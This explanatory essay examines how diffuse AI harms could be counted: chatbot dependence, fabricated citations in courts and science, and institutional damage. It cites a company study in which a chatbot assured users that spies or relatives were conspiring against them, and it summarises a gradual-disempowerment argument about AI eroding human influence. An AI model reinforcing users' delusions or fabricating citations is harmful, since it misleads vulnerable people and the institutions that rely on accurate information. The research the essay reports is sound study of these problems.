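| People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text | Yes, but the analysis adjusts for time spent |
| People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own | Yes, with the same adjustment |
| People who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable | No, participants decided how long to talk |
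| On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less | No, every participant used a chatbot |

The adjustment for time spent weakens the first two findings. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. Comparing only people who talked equally long therefore undoes some of the randomization, because people who talked for six minutes by text may differ from people who did so by voice. The differences were also small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients for the two voices were −0.04 and −0.03.

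The third finding gets the most attention and needs the most caution. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, so the result does not simply reflect lonely people choosing to talk more. But a breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to use the chatbot more. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign some people to long conversations and others to short ones.

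The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged only 28. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old patient who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT, and whose sleep and work suffered. After the first week of use, the trial's average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most participants had little dependence to study.

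### What companies find in conversations

Companies can look for dependence among far more people than any trial could recruit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress or attachment. The last column applies them to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, as NPR did for the first row.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Users a week |
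|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each problem, had outside mental health experts review them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. For emotional reliance, OpenAI tries to distinguish healthy engagement from attachment that interferes with users' relationships, well-being or obligations. It calls the figures an initial analysis and says they may change significantly as its methods improve.

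Anthropic has published much more about its methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They mainly looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, an effect they call disempowerment. The most common severe kind, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. In some of these, Claude assured users that spies or relatives were conspiring against them.

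They also rated attachment and reliance on a four-level scale. A severely attached user might say "I don't know who I am without you", and a severely reliant one can't function without the chatbot. Severe attachment and severe reliance each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. In about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people.

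Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and reliance as conditions that make harm more likely, not as harms in themselves. They found that signs of actual harm were more common where attachment or reliance was stronger. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018 percent, the user had done something they apparently regretted, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

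### Why a flagged conversation is not a case of harm

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and the software correctly flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, that adds 999 people. The company would report a rate of 0.19 percent when the true rate is 0.10 percent, and more than half the flagged users would not be dependent. If engineers then halved the false alarms, the reported rate would fall by about a quarter without anyone becoming less dependent. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases.

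Anthropic checked its software against human ratings on a four-level scale, and more than 95 percent of the software's ratings were within one level of the human rating. A conversation that the software called severe and a person called moderate could therefore count as within one level. When looking for users who treated Claude as their master, the software also mistakenly flagged some who had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

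The two companies also count different things. Anthropic counts conversations, so one very attached person who starts fifty conversations may appear fifty times. OpenAI counts users in a given week, which does not show how many people are affected over a year. The annual share could range from 0.15 percent, if the same people show heightened attachment every week, to nearly 8 percent (52 × 0.15), if they are different people each week. The low figure would suggest a small group with a lasting problem, and the high figure a much larger group affected briefly.

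Neither figure has a baseline. Although nobody was attached to ChatGPT before it existed, attachment matters mainly if it leads to something worse, such as losing friends or neglecting work, and people did both before they had chatbots. The missing baseline is a more obvious problem for suicidal thoughts and psychosis, because many people with these conditions would have had them anyway. Montag and Becker (2026) argue in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* that mental illness arises from a complex mix of genetic and environmental factors, so researchers should not look to AI as a single cause.

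Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that potentially disempowering ones became more common, especially from about June 2025. The cause of the increase is unclear. Users may have been struggling more, or they may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Improvements to Claude could also have produced the increase. If Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, users would submit fewer ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the rated sample.

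The consequences of a conversation can also continue after it ends. Anthropic's researchers analyzed each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next. They could identify regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably a minimum. User ratings don't make up for this missing information. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to potentially disempowering conversations, including those in which they seemed to have accepted a false belief. Ratings were below average mainly when users had recognized the problem themselves.

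Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic released the instructions it gave its software, so another company could classify its conversations the same way, but Anthropic's own conversations remain private. OpenAI announced its estimates alongside a reported fall of about 80 percent in unsatisfactory responses to emotionally reliant users. The estimates and the reported fall may well be right, but only OpenAI has the logs needed to test them.

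### People who may be better off

A count of dependent users would also fail to show how many people chatbots helped, and it could include some of those people as cases. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and one that suggests chatbots can help prevent suicide. Loneliness also fell slightly on average in their own trial, but this is weaker evidence of a benefit because the holidays or the time of year might have caused it. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few minutes of use a day makes most people much lonelier.

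Some people may become dependent because they were already unhappy. In the study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The teenagers most likely to become dependent were using AI for company or to escape bad feelings, not for schoolwork or entertainment. If this is typical, part of any rise in dependence would come from distress teenagers already had, and counting dependent teenagers would not tell us whether chatbots were making that distress better or worse.

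It is hard to tell dependence on a chatbot from benefit, even when users lose the chatbot or one of its features. When Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role-play, users responded online with grief, anger and distress. Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal. But many of these users said they had turned to Replika because of loneliness or trauma, so they may have been grieving for something that had helped them.

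## Damage to courts, science and other institutions

Researchers can't test or interview a court or a scientific field the way they can a doctor or a lonely teenager. To count the damage AI does to institutions, they would first have to define a unit of damage. For a court, it could be a case that a judge decided wrongly because of something AI produced. For science, it could be a false result that other researchers relied on. Nobody seems to publish either count, probably because counting would require knowing the right answer in every case.

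People count things that are easier to measure than the damage itself, such as invented citations and extra paperwork. These can be signs of damage, but they can also be extra work that the institution copes with.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show what the law is, so citing invented ones in effect misrepresents the law to the court.

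Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by a researcher at HEC Paris, tracks what courts have said about such material. According to the legal data vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587.

Charlotin generally counts a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system made up, but includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. Each entry is a court decision, so the Manhattan case counts once even though the brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Other trackers use looser rules. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts confirmed, suspected and disputed cases together, and warns that inclusion does not establish that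 anyone used AI.

The database had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026, and gained about five a day over the next five months. Some of the additions were probably older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

Nobody knows what share of invented citations the courts catch. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) says the known cases are a tiny fraction of American litigation and the undetected ones are the real danger. Opposing lawyers don't always catch them either. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which roughly half the cases cited in one brief either did not exist or were attributed to the wrong court. At the hearing, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

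In almost every entry, therefore, a judge spotted the problem before relying on it. These cases still do harm by taking up time that judges could have spent on other matters. But the worst damage would be in cases that never enter the database, where a judge believed an invented citation and the wrong side won. If judges checked citations more carefully, the number of entries would rise even though there was less damage.

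The clearest exceptions are errors by judges themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that two judges published faulty rulings. A ruling can do more harm than a brief because it decides a case and other courts may follow it.

### More cases from people without lawyers

AI also makes it much easier to write a lawsuit. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports on a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California examined 4.5 million US federal civil cases.

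| US federal civil cases | Before ChatGPT | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people filed without a lawyer | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Court record entries from these people in the first 180 days | Baseline | 158% higher |
| Sampled complaints that software flagged as AI text | 1 in 800 | 18% |
| Length and outcome of cases | Baseline | Largely unchanged |

In a separate analysis of 2.8 million filings, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same increase, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent.

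There is good evidence that AI caused much of the increase. The increase is concentrated in cases that mostly need standard documents, such as consumer credit disputes, and does not appear in patent or securities cases, which require expert knowledge. The comparison is rough, but if people were simply becoming more willing to sue, those cases should probably have increased too.

The evidence from the software is weaker. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. But this detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so it can't have made that mistake often. A detector's settings also matter a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes one that flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Californian complaints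 as researchers changed its settings. After calibrating it more carefully, they found signs of AI drafting in over a third of the complaints.

So far this is mainly evidence of a heavier workload. Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota calls the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts", but cases are not taking noticeably longer. That is only partly reassuring, because judges may be keeping up by giving each case less attention. More individual decisions could also be wrong without changing the overall mix of outcomes.

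Some of the filings that burden courts also benefit the people who file them. In Vermont, cases from people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100. Nearly all the additional cases asked the court to order the immigration service to decide a long-delayed application. Many of the applicants could not otherwise have afforded to go to court.

### Invented references, AI-written reviews and a flood of papers

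*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many invented references scientific papers contain. The researchers searched several large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Even before ChatGPT, a small and fairly steady share matched nothing, usually because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The researchers treated that share as the baseline and attributed the increase since then to AI. This method gave an estimate of 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone in the four collections they studied.

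The number of these references, like the number of statistical deaths, is calculated, and nobody can say exactly which of the unmatched ones AI invented. Searches for individual cases find far fewer. One search, cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), found nearly 300 affected papers.

The estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level. That seems reasonable, particularly since the increase was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

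Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many invented references go uncaught, which nobody can do for courts. About 79 percent passed the moderators of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. In a sample of biology papers that later appeared in journals, 85 percent of the invented references were still in the published versions.

A paper with an invented reference can still have a correct result. In August 2025 about one in 250 references on arXiv was invented, and most affected papers contained only a few invented ones. The count is therefore better evidence of careless work than of false findings. One direct harm is that the invented references tended to credit researchers who were already prominent.

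Counts of AI-written peer reviews are even further from measuring damage. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. The method estimates a share for all the reviews together and doesn't identify individual ones, so it can't show how many AI-modified reviews an editor caught. It also doesn't distinguish a reviewer who used AI to correct their English from one who never read the paper.

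A better unit might be a wrong decision to accept or reject a paper, although reviewers made many such mistakes without AI. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and they disagreed on 23 percent of those papers. Repeating the experiment with and without AI-written reviews would show whether AI makes the decisions less consistent.

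Submissions have risen especially sharply in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's main conferences, received about 800 papers for each of its previous two editions, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining the work. The limit should have reduced the total, so the underlying increase may be larger.

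This figure also measures workload. AI can now prove important theorems, so many of the extra papers may be correct, and twice as many correct papers would be good for the field. The damage would come from reviewers having less time for each paper and missing more errors, and the number of submissions doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Trust surveys and democracy indices

Composite measures are meant to cover an entire institution or political system. Since 1973 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much confidence they have in institutions such as the Supreme Court, newspapers and public schools. For each institution, Gallup calculates the share of people who answer "a great deal" or "quite a lot", then averages the shares. The average was 27 percent in mid-2022, then a record low, and 28 percent in 2025.

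ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so it can't have caused the long decline that preceded it. AI could still have done harm since then, because confidence might have recovered without it. Gallup has no comparison group, since all Americans have the same Supreme Court. Confidence also changes with elections, prices and controversial rulings.

Trust in an institution is also an unreliable measure of its quality. If AI introduced errors into court decisions and nobody noticed, confidence in the courts would not fall. If reporters later exposed the errors and the courts corrected them, confidence might fall just as the courts were improving.

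Democracy indices rely on experts instead of the public. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks several thousand experts to rate matters such as censorship and election fraud, and usually at least five of them answer each question for a given country. A statistical model adjusts for experts who give unusually harsh or generous ratings. V-Dem's electoral democracy index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1, including freedom of expression and clean elections. Half of the index is a weighted average of the components, and the other half is their product.

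Suppose a country scores 0.9 on all five. The average is 0.9 and the product is 0.59, so the index is about 0.75. If freedom of expression falls to 0.6, the average drops to about 0.83 and the product to 0.39, which puts the index at 0.61. If the score for clean elections fell by the same amount instead, the index would also be 0.61, because the two components have equal weight.

V-Dem publishes the components, so readers can see which one fell, but not why. Experts might lower the score for expression because a government jailed journalists or because it used AI to censor them. If a newspaper closed because its readers had switched to chatbots, the score might hardly change. AI has reached most countries at about the same time, so there are few countries without it to compare against.

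Researchers even disagree about whether democracy has declined. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that require little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and in 2024 reported little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers dispute this, partly because a government can weaken democracy in ways that don't show up in such facts. Working out AI's share of any decline will be much harder than agreeing on whether there was one.

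### The COVID-19 deaths that vaccines could have prevented

Damage to institutions can still lead to deaths. If people stop trusting health authorities and refuse a vaccine, some of them will die, and researchers can estimate how many. Katherine Jia and colleagues estimated in 2023 that COVID-19 vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated adults in the United States between May 2021 and September 2022. Researchers at Brown University had earlier calculated about 319,000 for a partly different period.

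These estimates are based on differences in death rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Unvaccinated people may also have taken fewer other precautions, which would make the estimates too high. But vaccines protected people so well that this is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

It is much harder to say how many of these people refused the vaccine because of misinformation. Some had distrusted doctors for years, and others thought an earlier infection had protected them. In a 2021 experiment with about 8,000 people in Britain and the United States, Sahil Loomba and colleagues found that false posts reduced the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about 6 percentage points. The experiment recorded what people said shortly after seeing the posts, not whether they were vaccinated.

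To estimate the cost of misinformation, researchers at Johns Hopkins University assumed that it explained between 5 and 30 percent of vaccine refusals. If the same range applied to the 232,000 deaths, misinformation would have caused between 11,600 and 69,600 of them. In 2023, the Council of Canadian Academies published a death toll for misinformation of at least 2,800 in Canada over nine months of 2021. It assumed that people who believed the pandemic was a hoax or an exaggeration would otherwise have been vaccinated on time. But some of them may have adopted that belief to justify a decision they had already made.

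The case definition makes an even bigger difference. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much Facebook posts had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Posts that discouraged vaccination but that fact-checkers had not flagged as false reduced it 46 times as much as flagged posts did. One of the most widely seen unflagged posts was an accurate news story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Counting misleading true stories as well as flagged falsehoods could turn a tiny toll into a very large one.

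This kind of harm can therefore produce a death toll. There was a toll in this case, but the share due to misinformation remained in dispute. To find AI's share of a future toll, researchers would also have to show that the misinformation would have had less effect if people had written and spread it without AI.

### When AI affects the people who do the counting

Overdose deaths left some coroners' offices far behind, but they did not make coroners worse at recognizing an overdose. AI could make its own harms harder to recognize, because the people who would have to count them use it themselves. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60 percent of federal judges have used AI at least once. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments, including invented citations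 in official documents. If a statistics office came to rely on AI and its staff lost the skill to check the results, its figures might become less reliable without anyone noticing.

In their audit of scientific references, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. An invented reference will eventually pass this test if authors copy it from one another. The effect is probably minor for now, but it makes the most widely copied invented references the hardest to count. Invented cases can similarly enter legal databases when judges discuss them in their opinions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines how the databases label these cases.

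In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much broader version of this argument. They reason that governments and economies serve people partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, starting with jobs, states and companies will have less reason to respond to what people want. The researchers compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. People could try to protect themselves by voting for new rules, but companies and governments that benefited from AI could use their growing power to resist.

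On this account, statistics on economic growth, crime and the efficiency of public services could improve while people lost influence and elections mattered less. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the loss would be hard to measure because "we lack external reference points". A coroner who doubts a result can test the blood again, but no similar test shows how well a government serves its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the process might weaken society's usual ways of correcting its mistakes and cause harms that people could not recognize in advance.

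Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these would measure how much people use AI, not how much influence people have lost. A government could use AI to draft every law and still do what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful assistance and harmful replacement as an open research question.

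*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one and Kasirzadeh's, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If institutions decay, they may interrupt that progress, since AI companies need reliable electricity, enforceable contracts and a stable government.

Kulveit and colleagues also assume that today's institutions serve people fairly well, which is debatable. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the US government did on 1,779 policy questions, and concluded that average citizens had little independent influence. Other researchers disagree, partly because rich and average Americans usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. But the study shows that researchers can at least try to measure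 citizens' influence, and that a baseline from before AI might not be very high.

A more general difficulty is that, if the argument is right, there should be little evidence for it. If official figures show no decline, a supporter can reply that AI has already weakened the people who produce them. To make the idea testable, supporters would have to say what other evidence they expect to see. For example, if AI were weakening a statistics office, people who recounted a sample of its cases by hand should find more errors over time.

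AI can also improve monitoring. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to help check more references than anyone could check by hand. STOC offered authors automated feedback on papers for its 2026 edition. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* proposes searching public documents for signs of how much governments rely on AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare citations with court records, which could help people who can't afford a commercial database.

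*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how well AI can check legal citations. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some mistakes that language models had made, and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system, which used GPT-5, caught 84 percent of the errors, but judging by its scores, well over half of the citations it flagged had no error. False alarms would be a bigger problem in most real briefs, where errors are much rarer. Newer models probably do better. The system also found mistakes in briefs that lawyers had written before language models existed, so tools like this could help establish the missing baseline.

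GPT-5 reliably spotted cases that did not exist, but it caught only about 53 percent of wrong page numbers and missed about a sixth of the passages that misstated what a real case had decided. These subtler errors may be becoming more important. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If lawyers use software that confirms only that a case exists, invented cases could become rarer while judges continue to read false accounts of real ones.

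## What it would take to count diffuse AI harms

A count of diffuse AI harms would need a case definition, an exposure record, a comparison group and a baseline, all of which the investigator at the wedding lunch had. Researchers would have to measure the baseline before people adopt AI. The count would also need an *agreed outcome*, a consequence that people on opposite sides accept as bad, and an *independent counter*, someone with nothing to gain from a high or low total.

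CDC can count overdose deaths without all six because a coroner attributes each death to a drug individually. Nobody can examine someone who reasons badly and determine how much a chatbot contributed. Researchers would therefore have to estimate most diffuse AI harm from differences between groups, as they do for resistant infections.

| Requirement | Weakened judgment | Emotional dependence | Damaged institutions |
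|---|---|---|---|
| Case definition | For a few skills, such as finding adenomas | No, only competing questionnaires | No, only for signs such as invented citations |
| Exposure record | Hospitals know when software was on; companies hold chat logs | Yes, but companies hold it | Mostly no, because people often don't disclose AI use |
| Comparison group | In short trials | Trials compare versions of a chatbot | Rarely |
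| Baseline from before adoption | For exams and some medical tasks | For loneliness and mental illness | For filings and references, not for wrong decisions |
| Agreed outcome | For some medical tasks | No | No |
| Independent counter | For exams and medical records | For surveys, not for conversations | For public records |

Dependence may have the best exposure record, but it has no agreed definition. For harm to institutions, anyone can search court decisions and scientific papers, but nobody records which decisions were wrong. Access to company data would help a great deal with measuring dependence, but much less with measuring harm to institutions. The colonoscopy case comes closest to meeting all six requirements, but its estimates still ranged from zero to nearly six extra deaths per 10,000 patients.

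### Usage logs as exposure records

Chat logs record exposure far more precisely than the union's membership rolls did for the New York insulators. Comparable records of asbestos exposure would have required each insulator to wear a dust meter throughout his career.

In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) proposes describing a person's exposure to AI by its frequency, its duration, how strongly the systems adapt to the user, the number of systems involved, and the person's age. One company's logs would cover frequency and duration well but miss much of the rest, because a student may use one chatbot for homework, another for companionship and a third inside a search engine, and may have given all of them a false age.

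Logs also rarely contain the outcome, such as a user's exam results. An education ministry has those results but no record of which students use chatbots, so somebody has to match its records with the chatbot company's for the same person, ideally with that person's consent. Nobody would need to read conversations, because the company could send a statistics office only the number of minutes each user spent with the chatbot each month, much as drug companies report opioid shipments to the DEA.

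But minutes are a crude measure. In *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, criticizes most social media research for relying on total "screen time", which lumps together people who have different vulnerabilities and see different things. Counting minutes of chatbot use would have the same problem. One student might spend forty minutes asking for hints and another forty minutes copying answers, and the Turkish trial suggests that only the second would learn less. Researchers would need at least a rough classification of what people were doing, so the company would have to either classify the conversations itself or let someone else read them.

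Companies already publish some summaries that outsiders can use. Anthropic reports which work tasks people bring to Claude, and how often they hand over the whole task instead of working through it with the chatbot. Economists have used these figures to measure different occupations' exposure to AI, though the figures cover only one company's users. Researchers can also use logs that people volunteer. The Center for Humane Technology praises WildChat, a project that gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish their conversations. People who agree to this are probably less likely to confide in the chatbot, so these logs would be a poor source for studying emotional dependence.

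The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to require access for independent researchers while the rules for AI are still being written. Existing reporting duties mostly cover severe incidents and referrals to crisis services, so they are no substitute for access to logs. The think tank cites social media companies, which it says have told courts that the published research is inconclusive while withholding the data that could settle the question.

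### Comparison groups when nearly everyone is a user

Researchers could compare teenagers who use chatbots with the 36 percent of American teenagers who don't, but the non-users may have stricter parents, slower internet or less interest in school. They will also become a smaller and more unusual group as others start using chatbots. Researchers can partly avoid these problems if the technology reaches people at different times or in different amounts.

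In an invented example, some schools introduce a chatbot this year and others next year. This year, scores on an exam taken without the chatbot rise from 70 to 71 at the early schools and from 70 to 74 at the late ones. The late schools show what would probably have happened without the chatbot, so its estimated effect is a loss of 3 points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the two groups' scores moved together in earlier years, and whether the late schools fall behind in the same way once they get the chatbot.

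A study like this was possible with Facebook because it opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared mental health surveys from colleges that had Facebook with those from colleges that didn't have it yet. They estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small effect on a large number of students.

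ChatGPT opened to most of the world on the same day, so nobody can repeat that study for chatbots as a whole. Schools, hospitals and courts do adopt particular tools at different times, though their staff and students may already be using ChatGPT at home. AI companies can probably make the cleanest comparisons themselves. If a company gives a new memory feature to a random tenth of its users first, the rest are an excellent comparison group until the test ends.

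Differences in exposure to AI are easier to find. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. The exposed group was therefore about 19 percent smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

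This is stronger evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, because a worker doesn't choose how well language models can do accounting. But it isn't proof, because exposed occupations had already followed a somewhat different path around the pandemic, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. Education could be a rival explanation or part of how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

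A similar study of weakened judgment would need test scores from before and after 2022 for people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employers send payroll records every month, but hardly anyone tests adults' judgment.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually express an effect on test scores in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. An IQ test has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a decline of 0.05 standard deviations is three quarters of a point, which is too small to notice in someone you know.

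A small average decline could still matter in a large population. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score falls by 0.05 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average rises from 2.28 to 2.56 percent. In a country with 100 million adults, that is about 280,000 more people who would struggle badly with whatever the test measures.

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

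n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For d = 0.05, the answer is about 6,300 people per group.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* had 54 participants, split into three groups. Even with two groups of 27, a study could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.76 standard deviations or larger, which is more than 11 points on the IQ scale. Families and employers would probably notice a decline that large without a study.

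Small studies also mislead when they find an effect. If the true decline is 0.05 and many teams each test 27 people per group, only about 5 percent of them will get a statistically significant result. A significant difference has to be at least 0.53, so all of these results will exaggerate the effect more than tenfold. Nearly a third of them will show chatbots improving judgment. A newspaper that reported only the significant studies would show its readers large, conflicting effects, even though every study was too small to measure the real one.

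All this assumes that nobody in the comparison group uses a chatbot. The next table shows what happens if some of them do, while everyone in the other group uses one and the true effect is still 0.05.

| Share of the comparison group using chatbots anyway | Difference left to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 25,000 |
| 64% | 0.018 | 48,000 |
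| 90% | 0.005 | 630,000 |

The harm to each user is the same in every row, but detecting it takes a hundred times more resources only because more people use the product.

Testing the same people before they start using chatbots would reduce the number needed. If their earlier and later scores correlate strongly, at 0.8, the study needs about 2,300 people per group instead of 6,300, because researchers can subtract most of the ordinary differences between people. Assigning whole schools to use a chatbot or go without increases the number, because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. If 15 percent of the variation in scores lies between schools and each school supplies 100 students, the number needed per group rises from 6,300 to about 100,000.

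An exam board or a large chatbot company could reach any of these sample sizes. Chance would then add little error, but confounding could still bias the result. If heavy users sleep a little less, that alone could easily produce a difference of 0.05. A study of ten million people would estimate the difference very precisely but could still wrongly attribute it to AI use.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 2 percent of users decline by a full standard deviation and the rest don't change, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, which takes about 39,000 people per group to detect. If another 2 percent improve by the same amount, the average doesn't change. The Centre for Future Generations argues that research on social media has this problem, and that a government which waits for the average to change will always act too late. The Centre is right that a small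 average effect doesn't prove a product safe. But researchers would also find a small average effect if the product did little harm, so they still need evidence about who the vulnerable users are.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small or conflicting effects, or none. Confounding could inflate the observational results, but the trials could also miss effects that operate across a group. Paying one student to give up social media for a month does not change what her friends are doing. Similarly, if a chatbot has changed how a whole class studies, taking it away from one student would not undo that.

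### The missing white-collar jobs

Researchers without a comparison group can compare the present with a past trend. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and a group called RAISE US used this method to estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. A chart in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) extends the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, where it reaches about 33.4 million. The shortfall is the difference between that figure and actual employment, which is about 31.9 million.

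These missing jobs are comparable to statistical deaths. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, so nobody can name them, and there are no layoffs for reporters to cover. Even so, the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs is easy to understand, and it made a headline.

About 700,000 of the 1.5 million jobs in the shortfall existed in April 2023 and have since gone. The other 800,000 were predicted by the trend but never created, so that figure depends entirely on the trend. If the natural growth of white-collar employment after 2019 was about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than the trend implies, the whole shortfall disappears. A slowdown of that size is quite possible, because 2005 to 2019 included a financial crisis and a long recovery, and the years since have included a pandemic.

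The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker still. The gap reflects everything that changed after 2019, including three years before ChatGPT existed. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it, but their report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute website, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", presents AI as the cause.

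Some evidence does point to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. The comparison between occupations by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is better evidence, particularly because the gap they found kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later. But they do not estimate a national total, and they found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 6 percent overall.

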